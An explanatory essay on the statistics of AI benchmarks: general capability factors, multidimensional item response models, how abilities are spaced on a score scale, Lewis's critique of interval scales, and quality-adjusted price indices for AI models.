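Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' results on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models and concluded that current ways of reporting results understate how closely benchmarks are related.

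The correlations between benchmarks are high partly because random error weakens correlations, and benchmarks contain less of it than human tests do, since they are longer and models don't get tired. The tests in Ilić and Gignac's study had a median reliability of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the parts of a standard human IQ test. Correcting for this would raise the average correlation between human tests only to between 0.51 and 0.57, so it explains a small part of the difference.

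The choice of tests probably explains more. Nine of the 12 came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. The three tests of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were practically one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this may have inflated the general factor. They call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only what the models have learned.

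### Mixing old and new models

Correlations also rise when a study combines models from different years. Suppose four models from 2023 each score 20 or 30 on two benchmarks, in all four possible combinations, and four models from 2025 score 70 or 80, again in all combinations. The correlation between the two benchmarks is zero within each year but 0.96 across all eight models.

In an example from Epoch, METR's time horizons covered models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covered only models released since December 2024, so its rankings were more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks. The high correlation in a sample of old and new models reflects a real improvement at most things, but it gives little help to someone choosing between two models from the same month.

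Krakauer measured how much of the general factor comes from the trend in scores over time. For 19 models with results on five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed only each model's distance from the line. The first component still captured 77% of the remaining variance. A general factor remains among models of similar age, at least in this small sample.

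He also finds signs that the factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after reasoning models appeared. The last group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

Krakauer's negative correlations between benchmarks are also weak evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component, 7 of the 10 correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it forces what remains of each model's scores to add up to about zero, and a higher score on one benchmark must be offset by lower scores on others. With five benchmarks of equal variance, this alone gives an average correlation of −1/4. The individual pairs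 are more informative: competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and simple word problems correlated with short programming tasks, both before and after Krakauer removed the time trend.

Model size has a similar effect to age. Kearns studied 4,395 models on 19 groups of reasoning questions. The average rank correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of the number of parameters. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors together. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences the abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory. This produced two large factors instead, which accounted for 41% and 36%, and Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had only been a proxy for size.

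The thesis's own results count against that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than including size. Even if size did explain the factor, it could still be a real ability that larger models have more of.

### "Claudiness"

The second component in Epoch's analysis was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to four benchmarks on which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio. It gave negative weights to two benchmarks that use images or video and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A colleague of the analyst saw these weights and said the component represented Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five that scored lowest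 were all OpenAI's.

Epoch uses "Claudiness" to examine why the general factor exists. One possibility, which it calls the "deep" world, is that a single ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. The other, the "contingent" world, is that models have many separate abilities and developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Both would produce very similar benchmark scores. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's later lead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1's in software engineering fit the same pattern.

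A better test would use a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had trained for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model.

### Benchmarks that mix two abilities

Epoch's analysis uses one score per benchmark, which hides differences between the questions. In September 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, published a method that works question by question. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* used the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. It relies on *multidimensional* item response theory, which gives each model several abilities and each question a discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the usual form is

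P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where d sets the difficulty. Suppose a question has a discrimination of 0.2 for safety and 1.5 for reasoning, and a model has an even chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of safety would raise that chance to 55%, while one more unit of reasoning would raise it to 82%. A tester who had labelled this a safety question would mostly be measuring reasoning.

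Ai2 found two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning, without specifying in advance what each benchmark was meant to test. The same two dimensions appeared each time the team repeated the analysis.

Some benchmarks did not belong in the group they are usually assigned to. Developers usually count BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, as a safety benchmark, but its results followed reasoning much more closely than safety. To answer its question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, for example, a model has to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence, so it can fail without relying on stereotypes. Burnell, Hao and colleagues had found the same with different models three years earlier, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which makes the finding more convincing.

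WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and Ai2 counts a refusal or a failure to provide the knowledge as the desired response. A weak model can therefore get a high safety score because it lacks the knowledge. Models that reason better tend to have more of this knowledge, so they score lower. If the discrimination for reasoning were −1, one more unit of reasoning would lower the probability of the desired response from 50% to 27%.

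The two dimensions partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Six tested reasoning and ten tested safety, so those were the most likely dimensions to find. A collection that included images or computer use might have produced others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors in safety benchmarks alone.

Showing that one dimension is too few is also easier than identifying the others. Ai2 found that HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, had much less to do with safety than its other questions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) likewise rejects a single dimension for HarmBench, because several dimensions were larger than random data of the same shape would produce. But the paper could not establish which abilities or habits the extra dimensions represent, and it limits its findings to the models it examined.

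### Four abilities, with people among the test-takers

All these studies compared models only with one another. A single ability explains the scores much less well when people take the same tests. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, average people score 77% and science and engineering graduates 98%. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people from other fields score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

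Suppose a graduate scores 98% on ARC-AGI's puzzles and 22% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, while an AI model scores 30% and 70%. A statistical model with one ability can't account for this, because whoever has the higher ability should have the higher expected score on both benchmarks. A statistical model with separate abilities for puzzles and science can. If the graduate has 2 for puzzles and −1 for science, and the AI model has −1 and 2, each has an 88% chance of answering an average item correctly in their stronger area and a 27% chance in their weaker one.

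In September 2026, researchers extended Epoch's index to four abilities and included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. They named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most:

- *Fluid intelligence*: ARC-AGI and similar visual puzzles
- *Scientific knowledge and reasoning*: GPQA, FrontierMath and WMDP
- *Agentic capabilities*: long tasks, such as paid freelance work and software projects
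- *Legacy QA*: older question-answering benchmarks

WMDP's position shows how much the results depend on scoring. Correct answers count as successes here, so models with more scientific knowledge score higher, whereas the same knowledge lowered scores in Ai2's data.

The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than a one-ability version fitted to the same data, with a total log-probability about 1,000 higher (standard error 33). This is strong evidence that one ability is not enough to explain the scores of people and models together.

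Identifying the four abilities is much harder. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the software had to estimate each test-taker's four abilities from about six scores. Many different sets of abilities fitted the scores equally well, and without further assumptions, different runs of the software settled on different sets.

The researchers added two assumptions. The first was a strict ordering of the human groups, in which experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts at everything, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. With only this assumption, the runs still disagreed. The second was a weak expectation that each new release in a family of models improves on the last, by more if more time has passed. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities. However, four runs placed the human groups much lower on agentic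 capabilities than the other six did, by 2.7 units on average, and also placed 18 older or smaller models differently. The two solutions explained the scores equally well.

These assumptions are open to question. A chemist with a doctorate may be no better at operating a computer than a skilled person from another field. Expecting each release to improve also builds some of the upward trend into the estimated abilities, whereas Epoch's own index ignores release dates. The researchers used this trend to forecast when models would overtake each group of people, and the choice between the two solutions moves those dates by months to years.

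According to the six runs that agreed, models had already passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, and would match experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027. That date may be too late, since the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was already 91% in December 2026, compared with 60% for the average human test-taker.

The Legacy QA factor may reflect which models took the tests rather than a distinct ability. Nobody had run the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly on any model released after mid-2024. Factor analysis looks for tests whose results vary together, and this can happen because the same older models took them.

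### Why studies find one factor, or three

In the earliest of these studies, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, with 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66%, and a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
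| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | A first component with 90% |
| Ai2 | 100 | 16 | Two dimensions, safety and reasoning |

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of pure language modelling, most of which measure how well a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text. Ilić and Gignac included none, so their analysis could not have found a language-modelling factor.

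The choice of models can also affect which factors emerge. Some of the 29 had been through *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) and negatively with predicting text (−0.50), which helps to separate the two factors. They might well have merged in a sample of only instruction-tuned assistants.

One factor and three factors can also describe the same data. The three factors correlated with one another, at 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, and 0.22 for language modelling and reasoning. Applying Spearman's method to these correlations gives loadings on a general factor of 1.0 for comprehension (the square of the loading is 0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22, or almost exactly 1), 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. These data are therefore compatible with a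 general factor that is nearly the same as comprehension. With 29 models the figures are very uncertain, and Burnell and colleagues describe the fit of their three-factor model as somewhat poor.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find four abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, but that model failed. A single factor did not fit well either. Their final model included the general factor, the smaller factor and three extra links between pairs of similar tests.

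### What several abilities do to an average and to an adaptive test

When tests draw on several abilities, a plain average still has a definite meaning as the average result on those tests, but it may weight each ability differently from what the labels suggest. Going by the labels, an equal average of Ai2's 16 benchmarks weights safety and reasoning ten to six. But BBQ scores mostly follow reasoning, and WMDP scores fall as reasoning rises, which cancels part of another reasoning benchmark's contribution. If each benchmark depended on only one ability, and all to the same degree, the actual ratio would be about eight to six.

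An adaptive test that assumes one ability can go wrong in a less visible way. As with the bank of law and chemistry questions, the result depends on which subject the algorithm chooses. If it chooses mostly puzzles, the test will put the graduate described above at about 2 and the model at about −1, and if it chooses mostly science questions, it will reverse them. It could report a standard error of 0.3 either way, because the error formula assumes a single ability. Choosing the most informative items makes a lopsided selection more likely, since the items with the highest discrimination on a single scale are usually those closest to the dominant factor. Items that depend on a smaller factor will seldom be chosen, whereas they always count in a fixed average.

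Groups of similar questions cause a related problem. Hardy and colleagues found that items on the Open LLM Leaderboard are not locally independent, so ability alone does not explain why a model tends to get certain questions right together. Ten similar questions provide less information than ten independent ones, but a standard adaptive test treats them the same and stops too early. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing that the usual estimation methods assume. For example, large exams have many more candidates than questions, while Ai2 had about 340 questions for every model.

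An adaptive test can estimate several abilities at once by choosing each item to reduce the combined uncertainty about them. This usually takes more items than estimating one ability. With ideal Rasch items that each measure one ability, reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 41 items for one ability and 164 for four unrelated ones. Correlated abilities need fewer items, because evidence about one is also evidence about the others. Predicting benchmark scores can take fewer still. In one trial of a multidimensional adaptive test, 16 items were enough to predict results on 112 other benchmark tasks with an average error below 7%. When the algorithm also considered how many tokens (short pieces of text) each item used, it reached that accuracy with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

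## What a score and a gap between scores mean under each approach

All the main methods give a system one or more scores, which should be higher for more capable systems. The methods differ in who decides which tasks count, who decides how hard they are, and what a reader can predict from the scores.

| Approach | Who sets the task weights | Who sets the difficulties | What changes when something is added | What the score predicts |
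|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal average, including AIQ | Whoever picks the reference machine | Nobody: complexity sets weights, not difficulties | New agent: nothing. New machine: possibly every rank | Average reward in an environment drawn with those weights |
| Benchmark average, such as the Artificial Analysis index | The makers of the index | Nobody | New model: almost nothing. New benchmark: the series starts again | Average result on those tests |
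| Anytime test | The agent's own results, within what the generator produces | A complexity formula | New agent: nothing. New generator: possibly every score | Average reward at the levels the agent reached |
| Adaptive ability test, such as ATLAS | Earlier models, through the discriminations | Earlier models, through their answers | Nothing until recalibration, then possibly every score | Chance of success on each item in the bank |
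| ADeLe | Nobody, unless a user combines the 18 abilities | A written rubric, which GPT-4o applies | New model: nothing. New items: small shifts | Success on items with a given highest demand |
| METR's time horizon | METR, through the tasks it collects | People, through their working times | New model: nothing. New tasks: possibly every horizon | Length of task the model completes half the time |
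| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, through its choice of benchmarks, and then the fitted slopes and noise | All the models' scores together | Possibly every score | Expected score on each benchmark |

Choosing a reference machine, setting benchmark weights and filling an item bank each determine which differences between systems affect the scores, and by how much. Readers can see this most easily in a published index, where they can change the weights and recalculate. In an item bank, the effective weights are known only after calibration. With a reference machine, nobody can work out the full weights, because they depend on complexity, which is uncomputable.

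These choices also differ in how much bias they allow. With a finite list of benchmarks, a system that leads on every one has the higher average whatever the weights. The weights affect the ranking only when each system leads on some of the tests, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did. With the universal average, the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of any two agents that ever act differently. One environment rewards only the first agent's action, another rewards only the second's, and a construction like Leike and Hutter's can produce a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to whichever environment is chosen.

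If one ability explains all the answers to the items in a bank, the choice of items affects how precise the ability estimate is, but not the value it approaches as the test gets longer. But when the answers draw on several abilities, the mix of items determines how much each one contributes to the reported "ability".

### Rank, interval and ratio scales

A *rank scale* shows only which of two things has more of something. Finishing positions in a race form a rank scale, because they don't show how far ahead the winner was. On an *interval scale*, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is a convention. A *ratio scale* has a true zero, so a 20-minute task is twice as long as a 10-minute one.

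Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every temperature by 1.8 and adds 32, so a gap twice as large as another stays twice as large. A rank scale allows any conversion that preserves order. Squaring a set of positive scores, for example, preserves their order but makes steady progress look like accelerating progress.

The same number can measure one thing on a ratio scale and another only on a rank scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a mathematics test. The first has 50% more correct answers, but it would be absurd to call that person 50% better at mathematics.

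### Gaps between averages

An average score is the success rate to expect on a stated distribution of tasks. If the test is a random sample of a company's own support requests, a model that scores 70% will resolve about 100 more requests in every 1,000 than one that scores 60%, and the company can use that gap without a theory of ability. But as Zhou and colleagues observe, an average depends on the benchmark as much as on the system, so it may not carry over even to another benchmark in the same subject.

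Gaps between average scores can also misrepresent progress. Suppose four successive models have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a Rasch scale. One benchmark contains only items of difficulty 0, and the other only items of difficulty 3.

| Ability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |

Progress seems to be stalling on the easier benchmark, where the gains shrink from 23 points to 15 to 7, but accelerating on the harder one, where they grow from 7 to 15 to 23. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes the same point about real benchmarks, whose designers may have included many tasks of similar difficulty.

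Two models with nearly equal average scores can also differ widely in estimated ability. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker compared Claude Opus 4.1, which answered 245 of 337 questions correctly, with Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 247. Under an item response model, Gemini's estimated ability was almost one standard deviation higher. Two extra correct answers would barely change the estimate under the Rasch model, so the gap must come from which questions each system answered correctly and how heavily the fitted model weighted them.

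### Lewis's argument that the curve creates the spacing

Item response models seem to provide the interval scale that averages lack, because in their formula a one-unit difference in ability has the same effect at every ability level. Lewis argues that this even spacing comes from the formula, not from the data.

The gap in ability between two scores depends on the curve used to convert scores into ability. Most testers, including Epoch AI, use the logistic curve. On that curve, going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes three times as much extra ability as going from 50% to 60%. If the curve were a straight line that stopped at 0% and 100%, both gains would take the same amount. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried both shapes on the data for Epoch's index and found that they fit about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

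Even a perfect fit would not settle which spacing is right. Suppose a tester takes the Rasch model and reports φ = exp(θ) as each system's ability and δ = exp(b) as each item's difficulty. The formula becomes

P = φ / (φ + δ)

and every prediction stays exactly the same, so no test result could favour one version over the other. But the four models with evenly spaced abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 now have abilities of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20. Steady progress has become exponential.

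Lewis next questions the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, which the software may only shift or stretch. He sees little reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. Without the assumption, testers could still use something like *Mokken scaling*, which requires only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. This method can rank systems, but any stretching of the scale that preserves the ranking fits the results equally well.

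The psychologist Joel Michell has pointed out that the spacing between scores depends on randomness in the answers and couldn't be measured if items discriminated perfectly. If every system above an item's difficulty solved it and every system below failed, a system that solved ten items would be ahead of one that solved nine, but the results wouldn't show by how much. Lewis isn't sure how damaging this is, because a gradual rise in the chance of success may contain information about ability that a sharp threshold loses.

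Score gaps are also harder to interpret because benchmark makers design tests to separate current models from the next ones. Lewis illustrates the problem with a deliberately bad measure, a model's place in the ranking of all models so far. The top rank rises by one if a company releases a big improvement all at once, but by 100 if it releases the same improvement in 100 small steps. New benchmarks that each cover a narrow range of ability could likewise make slow progress look fast. Epoch's formula can correct for this through the slopes, but only if the curves have the same shape.

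Lewis reran Epoch's code and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. Without the original method's penalty on extreme slopes, the ratio was about 2. Many of the new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. Lewis suspects that the index's single scale tilted towards those strengths, and that this contributed to the acceleration Epoch reported for 2024.

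Whether a trend looks straight or exponential may depend as much on the measure as on the models. Epoch AI's index has risen in a fairly straight line since reasoning models appeared, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially, but the two charts show nearly the same progress in different units. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, if the index rises by a steady 14 points a year, the time horizon doubles about every four months.

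Lewis thinks the exponential growth in models' horizons may come from the human completion times used to measure them. The time people need seems to multiply with each step in difficulty. A person might recall a multiplication fact in a second but need weeks of study to answer a doctoral examination question. If a model's ability rises through those steps at a steady rate, its horizon in hours will grow exponentially.

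Treating each added hour of time horizon as equal progress gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's, so that update would count as more progress than all earlier AI development combined. If each doubling counts as equal progress instead, the update was about a tenth as large as the gain from GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, to Opus 4.5.

### How well the argument holds up

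Lewis grants that choosing a different reasonable curve would change small gaps between neighbouring models but leave the broad trend much the same. People can also compare some very large gaps without a formula. Hardly anyone would call Opus 4.6 a greater advance on Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 was on GPT-2, and that judgement is enough to reject counting each extra hour as an equal gain in capability. Testers therefore know somewhat more than how models rank, but not enough to say that progress doubled.

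The steeper slopes on newer benchmarks are weaker evidence for Lewis's explanation than they appear. In Epoch's formula, a given rise in score counts as a smaller gain in capability on a steeper benchmark, so steeper slopes alone would reduce the measured acceleration. Lewis's explanation also requires the scale to have shifted towards what newer models do well. The slopes are consistent with such a shift, but he acknowledges other explanations for them. For example, most of the models in the data are recent, and the slopes of older benchmarks may appear shallow because those models score close to the maximum.

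The criticism applies more directly to METR's method, which does not fit a separate slope for each task. Slopes may differ between short and long tasks because a long task can fail at any of its steps. If a task has ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate for the whole task from 35% to 60%. METR's method can also wrongly make a model look less able when it does better. Lewis reports that changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes would lower its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve would get steeper and cross 50% earlier.

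Followers of Rasch can reply on more principled grounds that one unit of ability in their model multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7, on every item. This makes log-odds an interval scale with a concrete meaning, and the odds a ratio scale. Lewis accepts this for well-chosen items but objects that the scale measures success at answering the questions, not the capability the questions are meant to reveal. The reply doesn't apply to Epoch's index anyway, because its benchmarks have different slopes.

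Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checking which best predicted later results. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for others, gave the best predictions on Epoch's index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

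This is good evidence that the measures sped up, but it doesn't show that their units are evenly spaced. The researchers took the logarithm of the time horizons before fitting because this makes the trend roughly straight. A straight line would have fit plain hours much worse. Because they chose the scale to straighten the trend, its straightness can't show that the underlying progress was steady.

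The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for. Lewis notes that WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so no acceleration would be expected under his explanation either. WeirdML's data cover only about a year of models from before reasoning training, which is too little to decide between the two explanations.

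Outcomes beyond benchmarks could better test whether index points are evenly spaced. If every 10 points went with the same proportional rise in, say, the speed of software teams, the points would be evenly spaced for that purpose, whatever curve produced them. Ho and colleagues' formula linking capability to the logarithm of time horizons is weaker evidence, because both measures come from success rates passed through the same kind of curve, so a linear relation between them is not surprising.

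Evidence from actual work is less precise. Lewis notes that during 2025 and 2026 time horizons rose from about one hour to about five, while AI's effect on software engineers in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to a speedup of up to 20%, the latter with many caveats. He considers economic measures the least bad option, although they lag behind the technology and depend on many other factors. They can also mislead. One reader of the essay observed that Anthropic's revenue would equal that of the rest of the world economy in about three years if its trend continued.

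Another reader pointed out that even a temperature scale isn't equally spaced for every purpose, since removing one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers handle this by checking whether their measurements predict the outcome they need. That seems the right answer to Lewis for any specific use, but it doesn't work for claims about how fast AI is improving in general, because those claims involve no specific outcome to check.

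### A price index that depends on the spacing

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a calculation uses the gaps between models' scores. It estimates how fast the price of AI services has fallen after allowing for better quality. The posted prices of the same models fell only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but this figure misses most of the improvement, which comes when a company launches a better model at about the same price.

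Zhu therefore estimated a capability for each of 782 models from their scores on 64 benchmarks, much as Epoch does, and fitted

log(price) = α + β · θ + δₜ

where θ is the model's capability, β is how much more customers are charged for each extra unit of it, and δₜ captures how prices in month t differ at equal capability. The quality-adjusted price index is the path of δₜ over time.

Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones. Zhu was able to test nine of them and found that six worked differently for models of different ages, which may mean that newer models had seen the questions in training. When he removed those six and estimated everything again, the new ranking of the models was almost identical to the original, with a correlation of 0.998, but the price index fell more slowly.

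| How the study treats errors in capability | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws of plausible capabilities | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards typical values | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Best estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The figures are yearly falls in the logarithm of the price. In the last row, the price falls by 59% a year with all ten benchmarks and by 32% without the six suspect ones. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in both cases, but removing the six benchmarks roughly halved β, the price of one unit of capability, because it changed how the models were spaced along the scale.

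The strength of the evidence depends on the row. Zhu first reported a shift of 0.49. In the revised version, the method he had committed to in advance gives a shift of only 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so there may be no shift. But that method adds random variation to the capabilities without using the prices, which weakens the link between the two and tends to hide the effect. He finds a clear shift with both of the other methods. Zhu can't confirm that the six benchmarks were contaminated, but his main point, that the spacing can change by any amount even when the rankings match almost perfectly, doesn't depend on it.

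Zhu also checked his capability estimates against outside measures and found a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index and 0.70 with a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers. He calls these the least informative of his checks, since almost any competent measure would pass them. Rank correlations also depend only on the order of the models, so they don't test whether the gaps between scores are the right size.

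### Uses that need only an order, and uses that need more

A buyer choosing the better of two models for a job needs only their ranking, provided it comes from tasks like the job. To decide whether the better model is worth a higher price, the buyer also needs to know the size of the gap. The difference between the models' average scores on the buyer's own tasks provides this, because completing ten more tasks in every hundred has a monetary value.

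Some claims about progress also depend only on the order of scores. To find how many months open-weight models are behind closed ones, a researcher can look up when a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. To track falling costs, a researcher can follow the lowest price of reaching a fixed score. Zhu cites an Epoch estimate that this price has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Rescaling the scores without changing their order would change neither result, though a contaminated benchmark still could.

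A claim of acceleration compares the sizes of gaps between scores, so it is easier to defend when the measure has fixed units. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A change of benchmarks can't explain this, and the speed-up would still be roughly sixfold if the loss were converted to perplexity, its exponential. The faster fall in loss is therefore real, but whether capability also started improving faster depends on how much capability each drop of 0.01 brings, which may differ between high and low losses.

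Limits on development, such as the loss limits in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), use both the order of scores and the size of the gaps between them. Checking whether a model has crossed a limit requires only the order. Deciding where to put the limit, and how far away to put the next, requires judging how much capability lies between them. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

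Even the order of models' scores can be wrong when companies measure differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If predicting a word has a total loss of 2, a model that treats the word as one token has a loss per token of 2, while a model that splits it into two tokens has a loss per token of 1. A shared limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. The order can also depend on what is measured. GPT-4.5 ranks above o3 by loss but below it on Anthropic's capability index.

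Estimates of how many times faster AI makes research need a ratio scale, with "no speed-up" as a fixed reference point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses this speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks more concrete quantities, including the share of AI research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. These have natural units, so a rise in AI's share of research from 20% to 40% is a doubling of that share, though not of the models' ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests replacing a single score with specific milestones, or with side-by-side samples of old and new models' work.
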